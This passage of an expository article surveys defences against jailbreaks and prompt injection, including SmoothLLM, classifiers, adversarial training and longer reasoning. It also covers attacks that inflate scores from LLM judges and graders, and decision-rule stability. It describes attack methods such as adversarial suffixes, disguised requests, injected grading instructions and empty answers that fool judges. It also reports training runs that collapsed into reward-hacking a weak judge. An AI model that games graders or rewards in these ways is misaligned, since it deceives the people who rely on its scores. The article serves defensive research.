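4. If more than half of the replies are harmful, return one of those. Otherwise, return one of the harmless replies.

Suppose each altered copy independently breaks the suffix with probability 0.8. The chance that most of ten copies break it is

P(at least 6 of 10) = Σ C(10, t) · 0.8ᵗ · 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵗ, summed from t = 6 to 10, = 0.967.

SmoothLLM also returns a harmless reply when ten altered copies of the prompt split five to five, which raises the chance of stopping the attack to 99.4%. A single altered copy would stop it only 80% of the time. However, voting helps only if each copy is more likely than not to stop the attack. If each copy had a 40% chance, ten copies would stop the attack 37% of the time, slightly less often than one copy.

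Robey and colleagues calculate the probability that the attack fails on each copy by assuming that a suffix fails if and only if at least k of its characters change. In their tests on Llama-2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of such a prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, the formula gives a probability of 0.78, close to the value in the example above. If k is 12, the probability falls to about 0.09, and the vote stops the attack less than 0.1% of the time.

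This calculation assumes that random changes have the same 0.8 chance of breaking every attack. The program alters each copy separately, so the copies of any one prompt are independent, but the chance may differ between suffixes. If random changes always broke 80% of suffixes and never broke the other 20%, the average would still be 0.8 per copy, but all ten copies of a given prompt would agree, and the vote would stop only 80% of attacks. An attacker would look for suffixes among the other 20%. The copies also go to the same chatbot and the same judge, so a weakness in either can affect them all. A request in fluent prose keeps its meaning after a few typing errors, so every copy may get the same harmful reply.

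SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only for suffixes that are as fragile as its formula assumes. This makes it much weaker than the guarantee from randomized smoothing for images, which holds for every perturbation within a given radius.

Using more than six copies reduced the success rate of suffixes found by search from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2 to below 1% on both. Two copies reduced it to 14% and 3%, because both replies had to be harmful for the attack to succeed. SmoothLLM also reduced PAIR's success rate by 60%, nearly twice as much as the perplexity filter did. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which was no stronger than the ordinary one, but they designed it against a smooth approximation of the defence. The result is therefore only modest evidence that the defence itself would resist adaptive attacks.

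Using ten altered copies of a prompt requires ten runs of the chatbot, and the alterations make ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama-2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning to avoid this loss.

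### Training on attacks

Adversarial training, the most successful method for images, is much harder to apply to text. As Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the trainer has to know in advance which changes an attacker might make. For images, these are the perturbations within a set size limit. Nobody can list all the ways to reword a request that leave it harmful, so developers train on the attacks they know, and attackers find others. Training on text also takes much more computation. Robey and colleagues estimate that finding one suffix with the standard method takes about 256,000 runs of the model, whereas image training typically needs about ten steps per picture.

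Developers can avoid searching for adversarial text by perturbing the model's internal activations during training. Activations can change by small amounts, so the training program can follow the gradient, as it does with pixels. But a small change to the activations may not correspond to any real prompt, and a real attack may move them further than the training allowed. Rando and colleagues conclude that neither this method nor training on adversarial text gives quantifiable security, and that the original tests of several such defences overestimated their robustness.

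Making models larger hasn't solved the problem. Zaremba and colleagues cite a comparison in which models trained with more computation were, if anything, less robust on tests with harmful requests.

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers to check its chatbots' inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which an input classifier checks the prompt and an output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it. Anthropic trains both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. If the policy changes, developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

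*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first system added 23% to the computation required and refused 0.38% of real traffic. It was also vulnerable to attackers who disguised a request or a reply so that the two looked harmful only when read together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads the reply alongside the prompt, and then reduced the computation the system needed.

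They first had a cheap classifier screen every conversation and pass on only the suspicious ones, which, along with other efficiency gains, cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Replacing the cheap classifier with a linear probe cut it about eightfold again. The probe scores the conversation using activations that the chatbot has already computed:

score = w·a + b,

where a is the list of activations and w and b are learned during training. For one open model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe's scores are averaged over recent tokens, so one odd word doesn't block a reply. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.

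Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four versions. Each attack had to work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as revealing a serious weakness if it got more than five answers with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Real traffic refused |
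|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, but the evidence for better protection in the last row is weaker than it appears. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models. The third system's zero applies only to the paid testing programme. Outside it, expert attackers using automated tools and a lot of effort found attacks that worked on all the questions.

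The time needed to find a weakness is better evidence that attacks have become harder. The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and its one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but only 32% and 49% under two disguises. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the gap between the two disguises suggests attackers could find others that reduce scores less.

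### Giving the model longer to think

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computation on each answer while under attack, a defence that needs no extra training. Many of the tests used a harmless task in which the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, one more than the correct answer, or seven times the correct answer.

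Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of fixed strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first, because the attacker wanted the model to multiply its answer by seven, which itself takes some reasoning. But when attackers could replace tokens with any numbers they liked, the success rate quickly approached 100%. Ordinary users can't do this, but the result shows that the network itself was still easy to disrupt.

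Forty people then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successes, so the differences among the middle levels (15.6 to 16.8) mean little. Attacks found at other levels worked 36% of the time against the lowest level and 19% against the highest.

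Longer reasoning didn't reliably help with ambiguous requests, because more time to apply a rule helps little when the rule doesn't settle the case. An automated attacker could often reword a harmful request so that answering it no longer clearly broke the rules.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same split in 12 open models. One of their tests used prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while doing a task. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of the injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. But another model, Qwen3-8B, refused about 70% of harmful requests whatever the limit.

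If the attacker can read the reasoning, longer reasoning can make things worse. Wu and colleagues point out that if each token has a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that L tokens reveal it is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If each token independently has a 0.0001 probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In one model, the visible reasoning stayed free of injected instructions in about 90% of tests at the short end of that range and fewer than 20% at the long end. The final answer may still be safe when this happens, so these failures matter most when the reasoning itself contains secrets or harmful information.

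*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. Its explanation is that reasoning helps a model follow its safety instructions only if the attacked input still resembles something the model learned in training. Less robust models also benefited when the researchers made the attack smaller. Longer reasoning may therefore work better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

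### Why a low success rate can mislead

Rando and colleagues argue that progress on attacks against language models is even harder to measure than progress on adversarial images. Success is hard to define because people disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Some attacks that count as successes are trivial, such as giving the model a harmful passage and asking it to repeat it. There is also no agreed limit on the size of an attack, so two defences may face very different attackers.

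Automated methods usually find stronger attacks on image classifiers than people do, but human experts still find attacks on chatbots that these methods miss. An automated search that finds no attack on a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that none exists.

The automatic judges make mistakes too. When Robey and colleagues altered prompts heavily, the chatbot often replied that the question was a meaningless string of words, and several judges counted this as a successful attack. Failing to detect harmful replies is a more worrying error. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it blocks the replies that the judge would count as harmful, so it could score almost perfectly even if many harmful replies get past both.

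Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their pessimism. One is that we should expect slower progress now that researchers have moved from toy problems to real threats. Another is that a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the prompt, which might be easier than classifying every image correctly. But even this simpler goal is hard to specify, because people can split harmful information into harmless-looking parts. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models fail less often in typical attacks, but see little improvement in the worst case.

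They recommend more work on small, precisely defined problems. The arithmetic tests are a good example, because each problem has one right answer and nobody needs to judge whether a reply is harmful. Such tests can show clearly whether a defence works, though only for the task and attacks they cover.

### Recent tests of Claude

The most informative recent figures show how the success rate of prompt-injection attacks changes with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports them from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In one coding environment, every attack failed, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

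These attempts were far from independent. If each had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. Some situations were evidently much easier to attack than others, so the average success rate per attempt is a poor measure of how safe the model is in a particular situation.

Later Claude models did better on several tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injections in coding against the model released in June 2026 as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so if 0.41% is the rate per attempt and the attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside security company.

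*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study by an outside group, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests using four families of automated attack. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks. Attacks that used a fixed disguise almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but the judges are all language models and may share the same errors.

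Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test included. But when tested as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical-severity" way around its cybersecurity safeguards, though less serious ones may exist.

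According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's classifiers use a wide safety margin and will refuse some harmless requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

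All these results are for Claude, and many are Anthropic's own, so they don't show how Claude compares with OpenAI's or Google's current models. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement of filters. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier identifies sensitive topics and passes those conversations to one that uses more compute.

### Harder to attack, but not stable

Layering defenses can help because a single attempt has to get past every layer. If two layers each stop 99% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets through, but if they miss the same attacks, one in 100 does. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier gave better protection. Even without a proof of stability, turning a quick search into many hours of expert work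 is a real gain for someone worried about detailed weapons instructions.

After an attack succeeds, developers can also add a layer of defence without retraining the chatbot. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the technique that had prompted US export controls on the models. This is strong evidence that the classifier works against that technique, but only weak evidence that it would work against a new one.

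The argument against calling these models stable is that much of their protection comes from filters outside the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, the version available to everyone. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without such filters. The filters are also neural networks, so attackers can search for inputs they misclassify. Rando and colleagues note that detectors built on internal activations once seemed to work against adversarial images too, until newer attacks defeated them.

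A filter for harmful content also can't correct ordinary mistakes. If a few added tokens make a model call a positive film review negative, the wrong answer isn't harmful, so the filter lets it through.

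## What happens to a decision that rests on an unstable output?

A small change in a model's score can leave a decision unchanged, shift it slightly or reverse it, depending on the rule that turns the score into an action. Approve-or-reject rules can reverse a decision over an arbitrarily small change in score, which is the main reason to want smoother rules. But when researchers attacked language models that grade essays or judge answers, the scores often moved so far that a smoother rule would have helped little. Rules that pick the highest-scoring of many candidates add another problem, because they favour candidates whose scores are too high.

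### Two sensitivities multiplied

Call the model f and the decision rule g, so that an input x leads to the decision g(f(x)). If their Lipschitz constants are L_f and L_g, a perturbation δ moves the score by at most L_f‖δ‖, and the decision by at most L_g times that:

|g(f(x + δ)) − g(f(x))| ≤ L_g · |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖δ‖.

If L_f is 4 and the perturbation has length 0.01, the score moves by at most 0.04. A rule that pays each applicant a share of a grant, with the share equal to their score, has L_g = 1, so the share moves by at most 4 percentage points.

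Suppose the rule pays the whole grant if the score is at least 0.5 and nothing otherwise. When the score moves from 0.501 to 0.499, the decision changes by 1, which is 500 times the change in the score. When the score moves from 0.50001 to 0.49999, the ratio is 50,000. No finite L_g covers every such case, so the bound gives no guarantee for a threshold, however small L_f is. The same is true of argmax when two scores nearly tie.

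If the output for a $100,000 grant falls from 0.501 to 0.499, the applicant loses the whole grant under the threshold rule but only $200 under the proportional rule, where the payment falls from $50,100 to $49,900.

The threshold and the proportional rule cause about the same total loss, but the threshold concentrates it on a few people. If applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an error lowers all of them by 0.002, 0.2% of applicants lose a whole grant under the threshold, while nearly everyone loses 0.2% of a grant under the proportional rule. An applicant who scores 0.8 is also safe from small errors under the threshold, because the score would have to fall by 0.3 before they lost the grant.

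A smooth rule limits how much the decision step amplifies a change, but it can't shrink a change that is already large. If an attacker can move a score from 0.95 to 0.05, the proportional rule passes on the full change of 0.90.

### Judges and graders

Companies and teachers increasingly use language models to score texts, including students' answers and other models' replies. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise a judge's score when added to the end of any text. They optimised the phrases against FlanT5-XL, a small open model, on a fifth of the passages in two collections, and tested them on the rest. Adding four words raised the average score of chatbot replies from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5, and that of news summaries from 3.73 to 4.74. A text with the phrase nearly always ranked first.

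This happened even though the scoring rule was smooth. The score was the average of the numbers from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge model gave each. Moving 0.01 of probability from 1 to 5 changes such a score by only 0.04, so the phrases must have moved a lot of probability. This means the fault was in f rather than g.

Asking the judge which of two texts was better helped much more. Phrases fitted to that task raised a text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that such phrases are harder to find because they have to work whatever the other text says. But comparing 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 runs of the model, while scoring each one separately takes 16.

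In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as graders on 30 exam and homework questions, with 100 real student answers to each. They added text to the answers in three ways: instructions written by hand, instructions refined by another language model, and a long list of invented examples in which every answer got full marks. The attacker didn't know the question or the marking scheme. On average, the additions raised the score in 56.9% of cases.

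The results varied a lot between models. Handwritten instructions raised every score that Llama-3.1-8B gave, by an average of 40% to 83% of the available marks, depending on the subject. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, both kinds of instruction worked less than 10% of the time, but the invented examples worked 20% to 72% of the time. These rates count any increase in score as a success, however small, so ordinary variation in grading may account for some of the successes. A separate model that screened answers for injected text cut the success rate of the invented examples to between 15% and 23%, assuming every answer it caught then got its proper score.

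Similar attacks have worked on other kinds of assessment. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that one added sentence could override a plain grading prompt. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), text inserted into scientific papers strongly influenced every automatic reviewer tested, and the most resistant system detected the insertion in only 8 of 50 papers.

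Text not designed to raise the score does much less harm. *Measuring What Matters – or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that adding a restatement of the task changed an automatic grader's scores by at most 0.01 standard deviations, and that duplicating the whole response lowered them by 0.24.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many judges only have to say whether an answer is correct. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write such a verdict as the sign of a single number:

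F = z_no − z_yes,

where z_no and z_yes are the model's raw scores for the two words. The verdict is "no" when F is above zero, so this is a threshold rule whose margin is the size of F.

Appending short strings to wrong solutions of mathematics and other problems flipped the verdict 58.1% of the time for Omni-Judge, a specialised judge, and 27.5% of the time for a small Llama model. The rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma models tested, and zero for two other specialised judges.

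Some LLM judges accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted ten empty answers, such as a lone colon or the word "Solution", to judges that could see the correct answer. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on one set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average of the ten | Most successful of the ten |
|---|---|---|
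| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The larger Qwen model did far worse than the smaller one, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a more stable judge. A majority vote over several verdicts didn't reliably help either, presumably because the votes shared the same weakness.

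Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run failed. They were training a model to solve problems, with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge rewarding correct answers, and the model ended up producing stock opening phrases of fewer than 30 tokens. The judge kept rewarding these phrases, even though nobody had attacked it. Training reinforces whatever gets a high score, so it can find a judge's weaknesses much as an attacker's search does.

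Li, Wu and Liu later measured how often this happens. With an ordinary Qwen3 30B judge, 5 of 10 training runs on one mathematics dataset and 3 of 10 on another collapsed into producing answers that fooled the judge. After they trained the judge to reject such answers, none of the 20 runs collapsed.

### Rankings that depend on wording

A reward model is trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Developers use its scores to train chatbots or to choose among several replies. The reply with the higher score ranks first, so when two scores are close, a small change in either one can reverse the ranking.

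In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote a standard test of reward models in 28 ways that should not change which reply is better, including paraphrases, typing errors and changes of layout. In the original mathematics questions, every correct solution gave its final answer in one format and every wrong solution in another. Swapping the formats could reduce a model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to recognise the format as well as the mathematics, much as image classifiers learn faint patterns that happen to predict the label. The reward model that scored highest of seven on the original test was no longer the best on 18 of the 28 rewritten versions.

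*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives worst-case figures. A program used gradients to find the most influential words in both replies being compared, and GPT-4o reworded them, for up to 15 rounds. This reversed 28% to 64% of the rankings that four reward models had initially got right. The higher figures need some caution because they come from a test of truthfulness on which three of the models were initially right less than 30% of the time, well below chance. On a test of harmlessness, where initial accuracy was 53% to 74%, the rewording reversed 31% to 53% of correct rankings. All these figures depend on GPT-4o having kept the meaning the same.

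### Why choosing the best makes matters worse

Suppose three projects are all worth nothing, and an analyst estimates each one's value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the project with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that choosing the highest of several noisy estimates generally leads to expected disappointment, even when each estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, as the authors' 2007 correction confirms, because errors are then less likely to determine which project ranks highest.

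Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the case in which the candidates also differ in quality. Let s be the standard deviation of their true quality and e that of the measurement error, both normally distributed. Then σ = √(s² + e²) is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² = s²/σ² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The winner's score overstates its quality by an average of

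(1 − h²) · σ · κ,

where κ is the expected highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. If s is 3 points and e is 4, σ is 5 and h² is 0.36:

| Candidates | Winner's average lead over the mean score | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 5.7 |

With ordinary noise like this, choosing from more candidates still gives a better winner, and the only mistake is to believe its score. The outcome can be much worse when a flaw in the scorer gives a few bad candidates high scores. Suppose 1 reply in 100 is worthless but contains something that earns the top score. A system that generates a single reply returns a worthless one 1% of the time. If it generates 16 and returns the highest-scoring one, this rises to 15%, and with 100 replies, to 63%. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the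 corresponding finding for reward models. As the number of replies grows, the reward model's score keeps rising, but a better measure of quality peaks and then falls.

High accuracy on past data doesn't prevent bad decisions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that fits historical data almost perfectly but predicts the largest benefit for an extreme option whose real benefit is zero. Choosing the option with the highest prediction therefore selects the model's worst error. A rule that picks the highest score among its candidates does something similar to an attacker who searches for the input on which f is most wrong in the attacker's favor.

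Having more candidates makes the choice less stable. If n scores are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/(n + 1). That is 0.2 with four candidates and 0.01 with 99, so a much smaller change in a score can change the winner.

Hu and Tang measured how much scores overstate accuracy in systems that improve their own prompts. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements. When the system used the same 16 questions to score every version, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

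### Reasons to require a stable rule

Security is one reason to prefer the proportional rule to a threshold. Under a threshold, an applicant at 0.499 can gain the whole grant by raising the score by 0.001, whereas the proportional rule would pay them only 0.1% of the grant for the same increase. This matters most when applicants can see their scores, because those just below the line know that a small manipulation will win them the grant. It matters less when scores are hidden. If everyone can add 0.1 to their score, a threshold of 0.5 rewards only the tenth of applicants who were just below it, while the proportional rule rewards nearly everyone who cheats.

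Stable rules also make decisions easier to repeat. As the rounding experiments showed, a language model can give slightly different probabilities for the same text on different hardware. If the threshold is 0.5, an applicant whose score varies between 0.499 and 0.501 may get a different decision by resubmitting the same form. With an even chance of passing on each independent attempt, the applicant has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. An organisation could prevent this without changing the rule, by making the computation deterministic or allowing only one attempt.

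The reason with the widest reach is fairness. Dwork and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) that a system should treat similar people similarly, and expressed this as a Lipschitz condition:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) measures how much two people differ in the respects that matter for the task, M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, and D is the distance between two people's sets of probabilities. If two applicants differ by 0.002, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.002. A threshold that separates them breaks this limit, because it gives one a chance of 1 and the other 0.

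The condition applies to the whole system, so a stable g alone doesn't meet it. If f gives two nearly identical applicants scores of 0.9 and 0.3, a proportional rule treats them very differently. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar, which is often the hardest part of the dispute. When the outcome can't be divided, meeting the condition usually requires a lottery, which conflicts with repeatability unless the organisation draws once and keeps the result.

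### Reasons to keep sharp rules and repair the model

Some actions don't come in degrees. A filter can't delete 50.1% of a message, and a committee with one job to fill has to choose one person. Even where partial outcomes are possible, they may be inefficient. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the best auction for selling several items can require a discontinuous rule for who gets what.

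A stronger objection is that a threshold is unstable where the decision matters least to the person making it. Suppose a lender gains 1 if a borrower repays and loses 1 otherwise, and the score p is the true chance of repayment. The expected gain from lending is 2p − 1, which is 0.002 at a score of 0.501 and −0.002 at 0.499, so reversing the decision there costs the lender almost nothing. Lending in proportion to the score costs much more. If scores are evenly distributed from 0 to 1, lending only above 0.5 gains an average of 0.25 per applicant, while lending each applicant a share p gains 0.167, a third less.

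The borrower sees it differently, because a reversal means losing the whole loan. Much of the disagreement about stable rules is therefore about whose loss counts. A lender that cares only about its average return has little reason to smooth a well-placed threshold, but a public agency that must justify each refusal has good reason to do so.

Both rules perform badly when the error is large. If manipulation makes a borrower with a 0.1 chance of repaying look like one with a 0.9 chance, the threshold rule loses an expected 0.8. The proportional rule lends 90% of the money and loses an expected 0.72. Most of the attacks on judges described above caused large errors, which is a reason to focus on improving f rather than the decision rule.

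Repairing f has had some success. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

(f(x, y) − s)² + α · (f(x, y) − f(x, ỹ))².

Here, s is the score that the reply y should get for the prompt x, ỹ is a paraphrase of y, and α sets the weight of the penalty. On a set of difficult conversations, the accuracy lost to rewriting fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and accuracy on the rewritten replies rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety questions, the loss also shrank, from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but only because accuracy fell more on the original questions than on the rewritten ones, so a smaller loss doesn't always mean an improvement.

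Hu and Tang's results also suggest that more accurate scores help more than cleverer acceptance rules. Using more test questions greatly reduced the overstatement, but none of the stricter rules they tried did better over whole runs than keeping whichever version scored highest.

As with image classifiers, repairs tend to work best against the weaknesses that prompted them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues retrained judges on 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences marked as wrong, and the judges then accepted almost none of the ten empty answers. Li, Wu and Liu tried a large pool of new strings on one of these judges. On 2% to 10% of questions, at least one string fooled it when given in place of an answer, but no string fooled it when appended to a wrong solution. Rando and colleagues point out that even the simple problem of resisting small, bounded perturbations remains largely unsolved after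 more than a decade of work. Anyone who keeps a sharp rule because they expect a stable model may have to wait a long time for one.

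## Which decision rules stay stable, and at what price?

A rule that always picks exactly one of several options can't be stable at every input unless it picks the same option every time. A stable rule therefore has to return several options, decline some cases, choose partly at random, or act by degrees. The drawback can be very small when a model's scores change only a little. But if an attack moves a model from one confident answer to another, no decision rule can stay stable unless it ignores confident scores altogether, so protection against those attacks has to come from the model.

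### Some input is always on the edge

Suppose someone turns a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog by changing one pixel value by one brightness level at a time. For a 224-by-224 colour image, this takes at most about 38 million steps. If a classifier labels the first image "cat" and the last one "dog", at least one of these steps must change its label. Better training can't prevent this, because it is true of any classifier that labels the two photographs differently.

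A continuous function from a connected space, meaning one that doesn't fall into separate pieces, to a discrete set of labels must be constant. Turnbull and Čevora (2023) use a version of this fact in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* to argue that every image classifier has unstable inputs. They state the condition as compactness, which isn't enough, because a compact space can consist of two separate pieces with different labels. But the space of possible images is also connected, so their conclusion still holds.

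They also point out that unstable inputs do little harm if they are rare. A boundary between "cat" and "dog" has to exist, but it could run through images that look like neither, far from any real photograph. The limit therefore neither explains nor excuses classifiers' failures so close to ordinary pictures.

### Returning both labels when the scores are close

The inflated argmax, which Soloff and colleagues proposed, returns a set of labels instead of one. Given a list of scores w, it returns every label j that would become a clear winner if the scores moved by less than ε:

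argmax^ε(w) = { j : dist(w, R_j) < ε },

where R_j is the set of all score lists in which j leads every other label by at least ε/√2. Here ε is an L2 distance between lists of scores, not a perturbation budget for the input. The set always includes the label with the highest score.

With two labels, the rule returns both when the gap between their scores is less than ε/√2. If ε is 0.1, that limit is about 0.071, so the rule returns both labels for scores of 0.52 and 0.48 but only the first for 0.55 and 0.45.

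A simpler rule, which returns every label within ε/√2 of the top score, is just as stable but can return larger sets. With scores of 0.35, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.01, the simpler rule returns three labels and the inflated argmax returns two, because the third label's score would have to pass two others at once. Soloff and colleagues prove that no equally stable rule returns a single label more often than the inflated argmax, as long as the rule treats all labels alike and always includes the top one.

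A decision rule is ε-compatible if, for any two lists of scores less than ε apart, the sets of labels it returns share at least one label. With two labels, the rule returns only "cat" if cat leads by at least ε/√2, only "dog" if dog leads by at least that much, and both otherwise. Going from only "cat" to only "dog" changes the difference between the scores by at least √2·ε, which requires moving the list by at least ε.

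Compatibility helps only if the scores move by less than ε, so Soloff and colleagues combine the rule with bagging. Bagging trains many copies of a model on random subsamples of the training data and averages their scores. Each training example is missing from some of the subsamples, which limits its influence on the average. *Stability via resampling* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) proves that bagging gives stability for many kinds of output, with no assumptions about how the data arose.

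The theorem for classifiers concerns n training examples, L labels and subsamples of m examples drawn without replacement. For any test input, at most a share δ of the training examples can, when removed singly, lead to a set that has no label in common with the original one, where

δ = (1/ε²) · (1 − 1/L)/(n − 1) · m/(n − m).

With 1,000 training examples, ten labels, half-size subsamples and ε = 0.1, δ is 100 × 0.9/999, or about 0.09. So removing a single example could lead to an incompatible answer for at most 90 of the 1,000 examples. If ε is 0.03, δ reaches 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

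The theorem's guarantee covers the removal of a training example, not a change to the input. It holds at every test input, including one an adversary picked.

Soloff and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They used 60,000 training images, ε = 0.05 and 1,000 subsamples, each half the size of the training set. They removed each of 500 training examples in turn and counted how often the new answer was incompatible with the old one. The last column gives the share of removals that caused this for the worst test picture.

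| Method | Returned only the correct label | Average number of labels | Incompatible answers, worst picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, argmax | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
| One network, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Bagged networks, argmax | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| Bagged networks, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

Neither step was enough alone, but together they eliminated the instability and returned more than one label for fewer than 2% of the pictures. The main drawback was having to train 1,000 networks.

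*Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* reports an independent test on cause-of-death records, where a model infers why someone died from an interview with relatives or carers. Bagging helped unstable classifiers but made already stable ones slightly worse, because averaging over only 500 random subsamples adds noise. For one decision tree, bagging raised average instability from 0.2% to 1.3% when the researchers removed one example, but lowered it from 31.7% to 12.5% when they resampled the whole training set. Combining bagging with the inflated argmax was the most reliable way to bring instability close to zero. The researchers know of no formula for choosing ε and recommend trial and error.

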